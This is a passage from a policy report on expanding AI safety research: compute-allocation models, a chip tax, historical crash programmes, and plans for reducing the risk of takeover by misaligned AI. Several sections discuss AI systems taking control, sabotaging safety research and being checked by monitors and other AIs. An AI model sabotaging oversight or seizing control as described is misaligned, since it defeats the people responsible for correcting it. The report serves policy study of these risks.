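These probabilities are calculated from assumed risks in a single preprint and are not estimates of the real risk from AI. The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan decided how productive safety research is by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent, a figure from the same example.

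The size of the improvement depends heavily on this second judgement. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded rule would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause reduced the risk to 30 percent, the rule would leave it at 43 percent.

Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The same kind of rule then reduces the risk to 14 percent. A starting risk of 10 percent falls to about 5 percent. The funding threshold stays at 63.5 percent in every case because changing the starting risk scales the hazard from both sources equally. A regulator who thinks 75 percent is far too high can therefore still use the comparison between sources, if the rest of the model is sound.

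### Why Anthropic's accounts reverse the answer

Gan's main case assumes that customers can use all the freed chips, so customers should give up the compute at the 11.5 percent budget. But it also assumes that capability research starts with 50 percent of compute. Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026 for its share listing, implies a higher figure. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free Claude users.

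The larger capability research's share of compute, the less it is slowed by losing a given amount, because that amount is a smaller fraction of what it has. If Anthropic's split were 68 percent capability research, 5 percent safety and 27 percent customers, taking ten percentage points from capability research would cut its pace to 92 percent of its previous level. Taking them from customers would cut the value of their compute to 79 percent. In the model, the compute should come from capability research once its share exceeds 64 percent, even if customers could use every freed chip later.

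Anthropic also reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan concludes that the company already rations its customers to protect research, so a regulator should take the extra compute for safety from research.

That conclusion is less secure than the 73 percent figure suggests. If safety work accounted for 5 points of the 73, and free users and internal use for another 5, capability research would have 63 percent, just under the threshold where the answer changes. Spending is also an imperfect measure of chip-hours. Estimates for other developers and years fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI estimated that research made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only half in 2025. A single rule for the whole industry might therefore take compute from the wrong source at some companies.

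Other assumptions can also change the answer. The table shows how the threshold moves when one of them changes and the budget stays at 11.5 percent.

| Assumption | Main case | Alternative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | | | 63.5% |
| Capability research's starting share | 50% | 65% | 97.4% |
| | | 35% | 46.6% |
| Exponent on research compute in the pace formula | 0.5 | 0.3 | 98.2% |
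| | | 1 | 41.1% |
| Exponent in the value of customer services | 0.5 | 0.25 | 239.9% |
| | | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Nine-tenths | 116.0% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 36 months | 60.9% |

A threshold above 100 percent means research should give up the compute no matter how much customers can use later. The threshold depends most on the value of customer services. A lower exponent means customers get most of the value from their first few chips, so deeper cuts hurt them more. Gan cites estimates of how AI customers respond to prices, which would imply an exponent close to zero. These estimates measure only short-term responses, but like Anthropic's accounts, they point towards taking compute from research.

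### If rivals respond

The model has only one regulated developer. It represents a rival as a 12-month deadline, which stays fixed whatever the developer does. In practice, customers who lose service from one company may switch to another, which could spend the extra revenue on its own capability research. Customers would then lose less than the model predicts, but safety would also improve less.

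*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company splits limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a company more likely to win but makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. With more companies in the race, each shifts resources towards speed, so total speed and risk both rise even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

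Once there are more than a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe that another company causes, so it might as well try to win.

The number of competing companies also determines what happens when they all get more resources. AGI arrives sooner however many there are, but when there are few, the extra resources can also make it safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety. A government that gives developers cheap compute in the hope of more safety research would therefore need to consider how many competitors they have.

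UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, infers from their research that if one company can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and invest more in safety, they should slow down as well. Taking compute from capability research would then be more attractive than it is in Gan's model, as long as the rivals can see that the company has kept its promise. A public rule with audits might persuade them more easily than the company's own announcement.

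Other models give less reason to expect this response. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early when being first is very profitable, or delay release to learn from a rival's experience. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. A regulator should probably apply the same rule to every leading developer it can reach, without relying on foreign rivals to slow down.

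### If some of the safety work is capability research

Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute. If the developer mislabels some of its work, the choice of source has effects that his main comparison doesn't cover.

Suppose the developer takes ten percentage points of its compute from customers and reports all ten as safety research, but uses five for capability research. Capability research rises from 50 to 55 percent of compute, so the mandate speeds it up and the takeoff period ends about two weeks early. If the developer had instead taken the ten points from capability research and kept using five of them there under a safety label, capability research would have fallen to 45 percent. The mandate would have achieved less than promised, but it would still have slowed capability research.

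A regulator with weak audits therefore has a reason to take compute from capability research, even when the model shows that taking it from customers would be better. It could also set both a minimum share for safety and a maximum for capability research. The maximum would let it detect some capability research mislabelled as safety research, because outsiders can partly observe how fast the developer is progressing.

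### If extra compute buys little safety

Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge extra compute produces. Gan tested lower values for this productivity while leaving the underlying danger unchanged. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main case, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9 percent, and a government that relied only on a constant 14.5 percent share of compute for safety would reduce it to just 96.8 percent.

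Low productivity also weakens the case for slowing down. Delay helps by giving knowledge time to accumulate, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. If productivity is below about 16 percent of its main-case value, taking a percentage point of compute from research reduces hazard less than taking it from customers.

The model leaves out shortages of safety researchers. If researchers are scarce, extra chips would add little knowledge, but extra months might still help the existing team. This resembles the row in the table where nine-tenths of learning needs no dedicated compute. The threshold there rises to 116 percent, so the regulator should slow capability research instead of taking chips from customers for a team that can't use them well.

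### How much society should give up

Gan chose the 11.5 percent service budget as a policy setting and didn't try to show that it is the right amount. Jones asks how much society should sacrifice. In his model people cut back on every kind of spending, so the money needn't come from AI companies or their customers.

Jones starts with the value US agencies place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. He then lowers this amount because the danger may be ten years away, when a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to live, and because spending can remove only half of the risk. This leaves about 60 percent of a year's income, which he uses for W in the condition for spending nothing.

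If a country spends a share g of its GDP every year for ten years, the part of the avoidable risk that it removes in the baseline case is

1 − 0.5^(10g)

Spending 1 percent of GDP removes about 7 percent of the avoidable risk, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Spending 15.8 percent, the best level in this case, removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $850 per person, or roughly $290 billion a year. That is more than 200 times the estimated annual cost of Anthropic's safety compute.

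Across the random draws, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It rises to 18.4 percent if Jones also counts as many future people as are alive today. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that even at the low end of experts' estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure assumes the risk would be removed with certainty, so it is better read as an upper limit on spending than as a budget.

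Jones has said he can't specify exactly how much should be spent (Gilson, 2026). In his model, society can also spend the money usefully from the first year, which a field with perhaps a thousand technical researchers couldn't do. The model is therefore a poor guide to next year's budget.

Together, the two models suggest that if the danger justifies a sacrifice as large as Jones estimates, a service budget of 11.5 percent may be too small. Larger budgets strengthen the case for taking compute from capability research as well as from customers.

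### A tax on AI chips

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't model the tax, but the illustrative chip elasticities used earlier give a rough idea of its effects.

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on AI chips and the government adds a 5 percent tax. In the first year, with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.8, buyers pay about 1 percent more and buy 0.8 percent fewer chips. Chipmakers absorb most of the tax because they can't easily change production. Over several years, if supply elasticity rises to 2, buyers pay about 3.6 percent more and buy 2.9 percent fewer chips. The tax raises nearly $5 billion a year in either case.

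A tax of this size would therefore raise a lot of money without slowing capability research much. The government would still have to turn the money into research, and $5 billion is several times what the field's largest philanthropic funder expects to commit in 2026. Safety researchers would also pay the tax unless the government exempted them, and companies might build more of their data centres abroad.

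Each developer would decide whether to pass the cost on to customers or cut its own research. If Gan is right that Anthropic already rations customers' compute to protect research, customers would probably bear more of the cost. A government that wanted the compute to come from capability research could tax only the chip-hours used there, but it would need the same logs and audits as for a minimum safety share.

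## How fast earlier government programmes expanded research

A chip tax could bring in money faster than the field could train researchers to use it. Five US programmes give some idea of how quickly a government can expand research by giving it money and priority. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised civilian science during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and Apollo landed people on the Moon. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003. Operation Warp Speed developed and bought COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

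| Programme | Share of GDP at the start | Share of GDP at the peak | Time from start to peak | People at the peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | 0.005% (1940–41) | About 0.08% | 2 years or more | 1,500 in the agency, tens of thousands under contract | Radar, rockets, mass-produced penicillin |
| Manhattan Project | Under 0.001% (1940–41) | 0.4% | 4 or 5 years | About 125,000 | Atomic bomb, July 1945 |
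| Apollo | Under 0.001% (1961) | 0.4% (1966) | 5 years | About 400,000 | Moon landing, July 1969 |
| NIH doubling | 0.15% (1998) | 0.24% (2003) | 5 years | 7,000 to 8,000 researchers in NIH's own laboratories, many more at universities | More grants and trainees, no clear rise in output |
| Operation Warp Speed | 0.05% (May 2020) | 0.08% (December 2020) | 7 months | No reliable total, mostly company staff | Two vaccines, December 2020 |

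The peak shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The report dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but its figures fit 1945 better, so the table gives a range. The other shares are rough calculations from each programme's budget and GDP at the time. The NIH row covers the agency's whole budget, and the Warp Speed row shows total commitments rather than annual spending. The headcounts for the Manhattan Project and Apollo are common estimates that include construction and factory workers as well as scientists.

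Spending 0.4 percent of today's GDP on AI safety would cost the United States about $116 billion a year, more than 60 times what philanthropic funders were expected to give in 2026.

### Borrowing the country's physicists

In June 1940 four science administrators, led by Vannevar Bush of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. It had eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow. Within about a year it had started more than 200 research contracts, and Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

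The budget of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) grew from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third, a 23-fold increase. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts OSRD's total spending at $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

OSRD grew this fast because it used people who already had the necessary skills. It paid universities and companies to do the research, and favoured those that needed the fewest new staff, machines and buildings. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, its projects had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Nobody could have trained these scientists in 16 months, and most of this early growth came from them putting other work aside.

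The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT and the government agreed on a contract. By January 1941 it was testing radar sets from the university's roofs. It eventually employed nearly 4,000 people, including professors, students, recent graduates and engineers from industry. That is about six times the 620 technical AI safety researchers counted in 2025.

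OSRD made it easy for researchers to join. It could review a project within a week, and contractors usually began work before signing the final contract. It paid overheads as well as direct costs, and had an office that handled draft deferments for contractors' staff.

Companies were harder to persuade, and several refused contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then offered most companies the first right to patent what they invented, while the government kept a free licence for military use. An AI safety programme that needs companies' researchers might have to offer something similar, such as letting a company own a new monitoring tool as long as public agencies can use it.

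Gross and Sampat say that people were scarcer than money. OSRD therefore ranked its projects and gave radar, atomic fission and penicillin priority in getting the best scientists. It also concentrated on applying existing knowledge. James Conant, one of its leaders, later explained that the time for basic research is before a crisis. This is a problem for alignment, where much of the basic knowledge may still be missing.

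The government dissolved OSRD after the war, and several permanent agencies took over its areas of research. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) traces lasting technology clusters to OSRD's spending, with effects that continued until at least the 1970s. Preliminary evidence in *Crisis Innovation* suggests that these gains did not depend on later federal research in the same places. A temporary programme can therefore create lasting capacity, although OSRD was one of the largest programmes the country had ever tried.

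### Building plants and rockets

The Manhattan Project grew out of OSRD's research on fission, which began with a few hundred thousand dollars. OSRD had signed contracts worth $19 million by the time it handed this work to the Army in May 1943. The whole bomb project cost $2.2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2022 dollars, so OSRD's fission research accounted for less than 1 percent of the cost. The Army also paid for research, including at Los Alamos, but much of its money went into producing uranium and plutonium.

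Producing bomb material was the slow step. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, but their experimental reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. OSRD had been pursuing five production methods at once because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. Its leaders had already proposed that the Army start building pilot plants for all five. Researchers soon dropped two, and the Army continued with the other three.

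This approach saved time but made the cost hard to predict. The Congressional Research Service puts the original estimate at $148 million, about a fifteenth of what the project cost. Wartime secrecy helped the Army pay the difference. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. An AI safety programme in peacetime couldn't count on Congress doing the same.

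Apollo had no war powers and relied on annual appropriations and contracts with industry. It cost about $133 billion in 2022 dollars over 14 years, with 63 percent going to the Saturn V rocket and the spacecraft. Apollo had more time to recruit than the wartime projects, and Congress had begun paying for more graduate fellowships in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Some of its engineers were probably newly trained, while others came from aircraft and missile work.

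Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing, because engineers had to design and build the equipment before anyone could fly it. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and the programme ended in 1973. The Manhattan Project's funding also fell quickly, but a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its plants and laboratories. Skilled teams are easier to keep together when another organisation has work ready for them.

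### What happened after the NIH doubling

The NIH case is closer to ordinary research policy. The agency's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76 percent increase after inflation. Growth then nearly stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6 percent lower in real terms than in 2004, according to *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). The paper tracked what happened to proposals for new projects under NIH's main research grant.

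| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award, before inflation | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

In 2006 NIH made only 4 percent more of these awards than it had before its budget doubled. The average award had grown by two-thirds, and more researchers were competing. Scientists responded to the lower odds by submitting more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's applications.

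Young researchers bore much of the burden. During the doubling, the number of postdocs, who work in temporary jobs after their doctorates, grew by 18 percent in biology, while senior life-science faculty grew by 13 percent. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. About three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 percent could expect a position in academic research.

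This trend began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists received their first main NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s and 43 in 2005. But NIH could have used the extra money to help younger scientists become independent, and it didn't.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the danger of a sudden rise with a simple model of the number of researchers, K:

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ) × Kₜ₋₁

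I is the number of newcomers in year t, and δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave every year. It needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 researchers in five equal yearly steps, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so openings for newcomers fall by nearly two-thirds even though the number of researchers holds steady.

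If the field grows over ten years instead, it never needs more than 195 newcomers a year. Hiring people and setting up laboratories may also cause disruption that rises faster than the number of people added. If disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, the ten-year plan causes half as much in total.

The slower plan also provides 2,500 fewer years of research over the decade. That may be acceptable in biology, but it would be a serious loss if dangerous AI systems arrived within five years. A government that expands safety research quickly for this reason should tell trainees how many jobs it expects to fund afterwards. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest that universities set aside part of each grant to support researchers when funding levels off.

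It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. US laboratories' output of biomedical papers kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. A comparison of scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 found that winning had only a small effect on publications. Some of the extra money may have gone into higher pay, or into better papers rather than more of them. Freeman and Van Reenen say they can't tell what would have happened without the doubling, but think slower budget growth would probably have achieved more.

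### Paying for vaccines before the results

Operation Warp Speed started in May 2020 with about $10 billion, and its budget had reached roughly $18 billion by December. The government backed several vaccine candidates, helped companies run large trials and paid for factories to make doses before the trials ended. It also used the Defense Production Act to give the companies' suppliers priority for scarce materials.

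Some of these bets failed. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion in May 2020, but the United States never authorised the company's vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if it was authorised. Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, seven months after Warp Speed began.

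The seven months exclude most of the research. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA vaccines since the 1990s. While studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, researchers had learned how to stabilise the protein that COVID-19 vaccines target. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began. The programme mostly shortened the steps between a promising vaccine and a large supply of doses, and it didn't have time to train a new generation of vaccine scientists.

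Gross and Sampat consider Warp Speed successful but too narrow. The pandemic also raised urgent questions about treatments, testing and how to keep schools open, and no single agency coordinated research on all of them. NIH was slow to change direction, partly because scientists proposed their own projects and reviews were lengthy. In 2021 the new administration dropped the Warp Speed name, and the health department's joint operation with the military ended that December.

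### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

The economist Samuel Hammond made the best-known proposal in May 2023, in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety*. His follow-up, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), stressed that in only two years forecasters had moved their estimate for the arrival of a "weak" form of AGI from around 2040 to 2026.

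Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would gather leading researchers to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. A forum post, *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, describes a later version, in which scientists and officials accept the danger only months or a few years before AGI. The post doesn't argue that this is likely or desirable.

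Other proposals with the same name are mainly for capability research. In 2024 a US congressional commission, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as the model for such a race because it drew on more of society. A national AGI project might employ many safety researchers, but most of its budget wouldn't count as funding for AI safety research.

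Critics object to both kinds of proposal. Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science, whereas private companies lead AI development.

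### Where the comparison fails

The biggest problem with comparing AI safety research to the Manhattan Project and Apollo is that it has no agreed finished product. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them home. The government was the customer for both. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which had several conflicting goals and depended on private companies to use the results. Energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, but observers generally consider it less successful.

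AI safety research looks more like energy research in both respects. It has to deal with misuse, deception and loss of control, and companies must adopt most of its results. There isn't yet a plan for the hardest part, aligning superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company doesn't have one, as Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* By contrast, the bomb's designers in 1942 didn't know which of five production methods would succeed, but they knew what each had to produce and could measure the output.

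Success is also harder to verify in AI safety. In Pfizer's main trial, 170 people caught COVID-19, 162 of whom had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. No similar trial can show that a future AI system will behave safely in situations nobody has tested. RESI, a non-profit institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, notes that tests can find failures but can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. It wants to define safety precisely and develop designs that researchers can analyse before release. If that works, a later programme would have a clearer target, but RESI is still doing the basic research that a crash programme would need at the outset.

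Today's AI experts also work for different employers than the wartime physicists did. OSRD's ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent of its research money, while its ten largest company contractors received 12.5 percent. Universities could lend their physicists, and the war gave them a reason to go. Many leading AI researchers work for companies that pay them partly in shares. Investors have also put $23 billion into 29 new AI laboratories in two years, as Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* That is more than twice what OSRD spent during the war, adjusted for inflation. Some of these laboratories say they will work on safety, but the money gives researchers another reason to turn down a government job.

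### Where safety research has an advantage

An AI safety programme needs much less construction because large data centres already exist. Researchers can run many experiments on small models in an afternoon, and another company can copy a successful method without building a factory. OSRD, by comparison, had to help manufacturers produce radar sets and then send scientists to the front to show soldiers how to use them.

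This advantage removes a long delay, but it doesn't make it easier to hire people with research judgement. The Manhattan Project and Apollo could spend much of their money on plants, rockets and people to build them. A safety programme would run short of experienced researchers sooner, so a budget on Apollo's scale could produce far less than the comparison with Apollo suggests.

A government could still copy Warp Speed for some safety work. It could pay several companies to develop competing systems that protect model parameters from theft, and promise to buy one if independent testers fail to break in. It could do the same for a monitor that catches a stated percentage of planted sabotage attempts. Such contracts would suit only problems whose solutions researchers can test well.

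Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is sometimes a better model than the Manhattan Project, particularly for problems with many goals and users. OSRD managed dozens of research programmes at once and could move people between them. In its penicillin programme, chemists tried to make the drug synthetically while companies learned to grow more of it from mould. The chemists had promising results within months but did not succeed during the war, while the companies produced enough for Allied troops and civilians. An AI safety programme could hedge similarly, with some researchers improving the monitoring of today's systems while others look for a method that would work on much more capable ones.

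## Planning when political support is uncertain

The wartime programmes, Apollo and Warp Speed all had a president's support, and each shrank or closed once its task no longer seemed urgent. Someone planning to expand AI safety research can't know how much support it will have. Political will, meaning how much governments and company leaders will give up to reduce AI risk, affects how much money and compute researchers get. It also affects lead time, the months or years a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

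### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes what people could do at five levels of political will. His plans address the danger that AI systems with aims of their own take control from people.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | What safety researchers could do | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
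| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Carry out a large research programme while AI improves slowly | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on the most urgent safety problems | Between A and D |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Make AI systems just trustworthy enough to take over the safety work | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | Use a small amount of compute on the cheapest safeguards | 45% |
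| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will | 75% |

Under Plan D, perhaps ten people in each company try to put safety measures in place. At the other extreme, *Ten people on the inside* describes a "safety case" regime, in which AI would pose very little risk if every developer were equally cautious. Competition makes that level of caution unlikely.

Greenblatt recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. An illustrative calculation shows why that can make sense. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk by 38 percentage points, so a campaign with a 1 percent chance of achieving this would lower it by 0.38 points on average. Moving the world from Plan E to Plan D would lower the risk by 30 points, so ten people inside a company with a 10 percent chance of achieving this would lower it by 3 points on average.

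### How much weight the estimates can bear

The percentages are one expert's judgements, because nobody has tried any of these plans against an AI system able to take control. They depend on how hard he thinks alignment is and how well he assumes people would carry out each plan. He has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19 percent and left Plan D at about 45 percent. With these estimates, an international agreement would cut the risk by 58 percent, compared with 84 percent under his original figures. Those original figures now seem to require an almost ideal Plan A.

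Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe under a similar plan at roughly 15 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. That is close to Greenblatt's revised figure, but the two men worked on the same scenario, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

The 26-point gap between A and D probably also overstates the effect of the plan. Governments able to negotiate a strict agreement would probably be more competent in other ways. They might protect AI models from theft better and respond faster to accidents. Some of the gap would come from these advantages, so a government that signed the same agreement without them would gain less.

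### When to use a short lead

A company with a few months' lead has to decide when to slow down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft advice for this situation, assuming a lead of 1 to 12 months and leaders willing to make large sacrifices.

The company first prepares, until AI has made its research and development about three times as fast. It then uses AI systems for safety research while guarding against the systems sabotaging it. When the systems are nearly able to run both AI development and safety research, the company pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It saves some of the lead so that the AI systems have time to build their successors safely.

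The reason to wait is that a later pause produces more research per month. Suppose AI help makes a safety team three times as productive at first and ten times as productive later. A six-month pause would yield 18 months' worth of unassisted research if the company took it early and 60 months' worth if it took it late.

Gan's model, by contrast, favours doing safety work early, partly because his formula for safety learning doesn't include help from AI. The two recommendations also concern different resources, so a company could move compute to safety research early and save its pause for later. It would have to pause sooner if it could no longer control its systems. An unusually large lead would also allow it to pause sooner.

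If security is poor and a foreign rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the rival will slow down when the leader does. The leader then loses little by slowing early.

Takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of this plan. A lead of a few months also leaves no time to recruit. If a company needs three months to assign staff, free up chips and write tests, a six-month lead gives it only three months of research. Government spending on people and tests two years earlier could therefore double that research time, even if the government can't lengthen the lead.

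### How AI 2040 would gain ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* turns the first of Greenblatt's plans into a year-by-year scenario. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the method as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

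The scenario's Plans A to D differ slightly from Greenblatt's. Its Plan D is the default race, in which companies automate AI research as fast as they can. In Plan C, the US slows by no more than a few months so that it stays ahead of China, and in Plan B it also tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotage. The scenario has no Plan E, but it has a Plan S, which shuts down advanced AI development.

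In Plan A, each country keeps regulating its own companies and can check what the other is doing. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level do most of the research needed to align more powerful ones. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

The two countries also prepare for the agreement to fail. If it did, they would by then have many more chips, so a renewed race would be faster than the old one. They could therefore place new data centres in third countries, where either could destroy the other's without attacking its territory.

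Astral Codex Ten explains why the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. Arms-control agreements break down, as the New START nuclear treaty between the US and Russia did. A country that secretly kept 1.5 percent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and methods would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on hardware small enough to hide. Governments can therefore rely on a lead time of about ten years at most, according to the plan.

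### Who would do ten years of research

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. He considers it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

A thousand people working for ten years supply 10,000 years of research. Even a million AI systems working at human speed would supply the same amount in less than four days. But if each qualified person could check the work of 1,000 systems, checking all of them would take 1,000 qualified people, about as many as the field has now.

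The plan depends on those checks. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the AI researchers, and people would review anything suspicious. Even so, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes his view that the plan might succeed mainly by producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. The earlier finding that AI agents gave up too soon on open-ended research supports his worry, although it concerned much weaker systems.

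In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors responds to a similar concern by saying that many people would have many years to make progress with access to roughly human-level AI. The author also wishes the team had thought more carefully about making AI systems good enough at philosophy, where people may not be able to recognise a correct answer.

Total research transparency would let more people help with this work. The long timetable also gives governments a reason to start now on training programmes that take years, because students who begin doctorates in 2027 would finish in time for the pause at expert-level AI. Under Plan C, most of them would probably finish too late.

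### Plans with many conditions

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Much of the difficulty is political. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the scenario assumes leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by 2028. The reader also asks why a government with that view would not nationalize AI companies, a possibility the scenario omits.

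*We need breadth first AI safety plans* objects more generally to plans that fail if any one condition fails. It lists eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight held.

A plan is more likely to succeed if it has alternative routes to its goal. Part of Google's plan, for example, can succeed if developers can align the first AI system that helps with alignment, or if they can easily spot misalignment. With three independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of working, at least one would work 87.5 percent of the time. Real routes are rarely independent, since one surprise about how AI systems learn could block several. A planner should therefore look for routes that would fail for different reasons.

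Plan A may be less fragile than its length suggests. According to thezvi, Greenblatt considers it reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit. Kokotajlo has also dropped one condition and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on US progress, so a US slowdown would slow them too.

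Planners can also test a plan against several political futures. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, both at MIRI, described four in 2025. In the first, countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI and eventually agree to halt its development. In the second, the US runs a national project and tries to control AI worldwide. In the third, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do today. In the fourth, countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher favour the halt and consider the risk in the other three unacceptable.

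These futures describe only what governments do, while Greenblatt's plans also cover how hard companies try. A government could run a national project and still give safety researchers almost no compute.

Government experts who can test models and better security for model parameters would be useful in most of these futures. The experts could advise a national project, inspect companies under light regulation, or help decide when to end a halt. A very large public cluster is a riskier investment, since an international halt might forbid some of the training it was built to run.

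### Whether planners can change political will

Under Greenblatt's framework, planners estimate political will and then choose the matching plan. Some advocates who brief policymakers object that this treats political will as fixed, when people can change it. They think the main shortage now is of leaders who understand the danger, and that more research does little to fix it.

Some evidence suggests that political leaders are paying more attention to AI risk. By one count in mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In Canada, a single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. These are signs of attention more than of political will, because it is much easier for a politician to talk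 about a risk than to fund work to reduce it.

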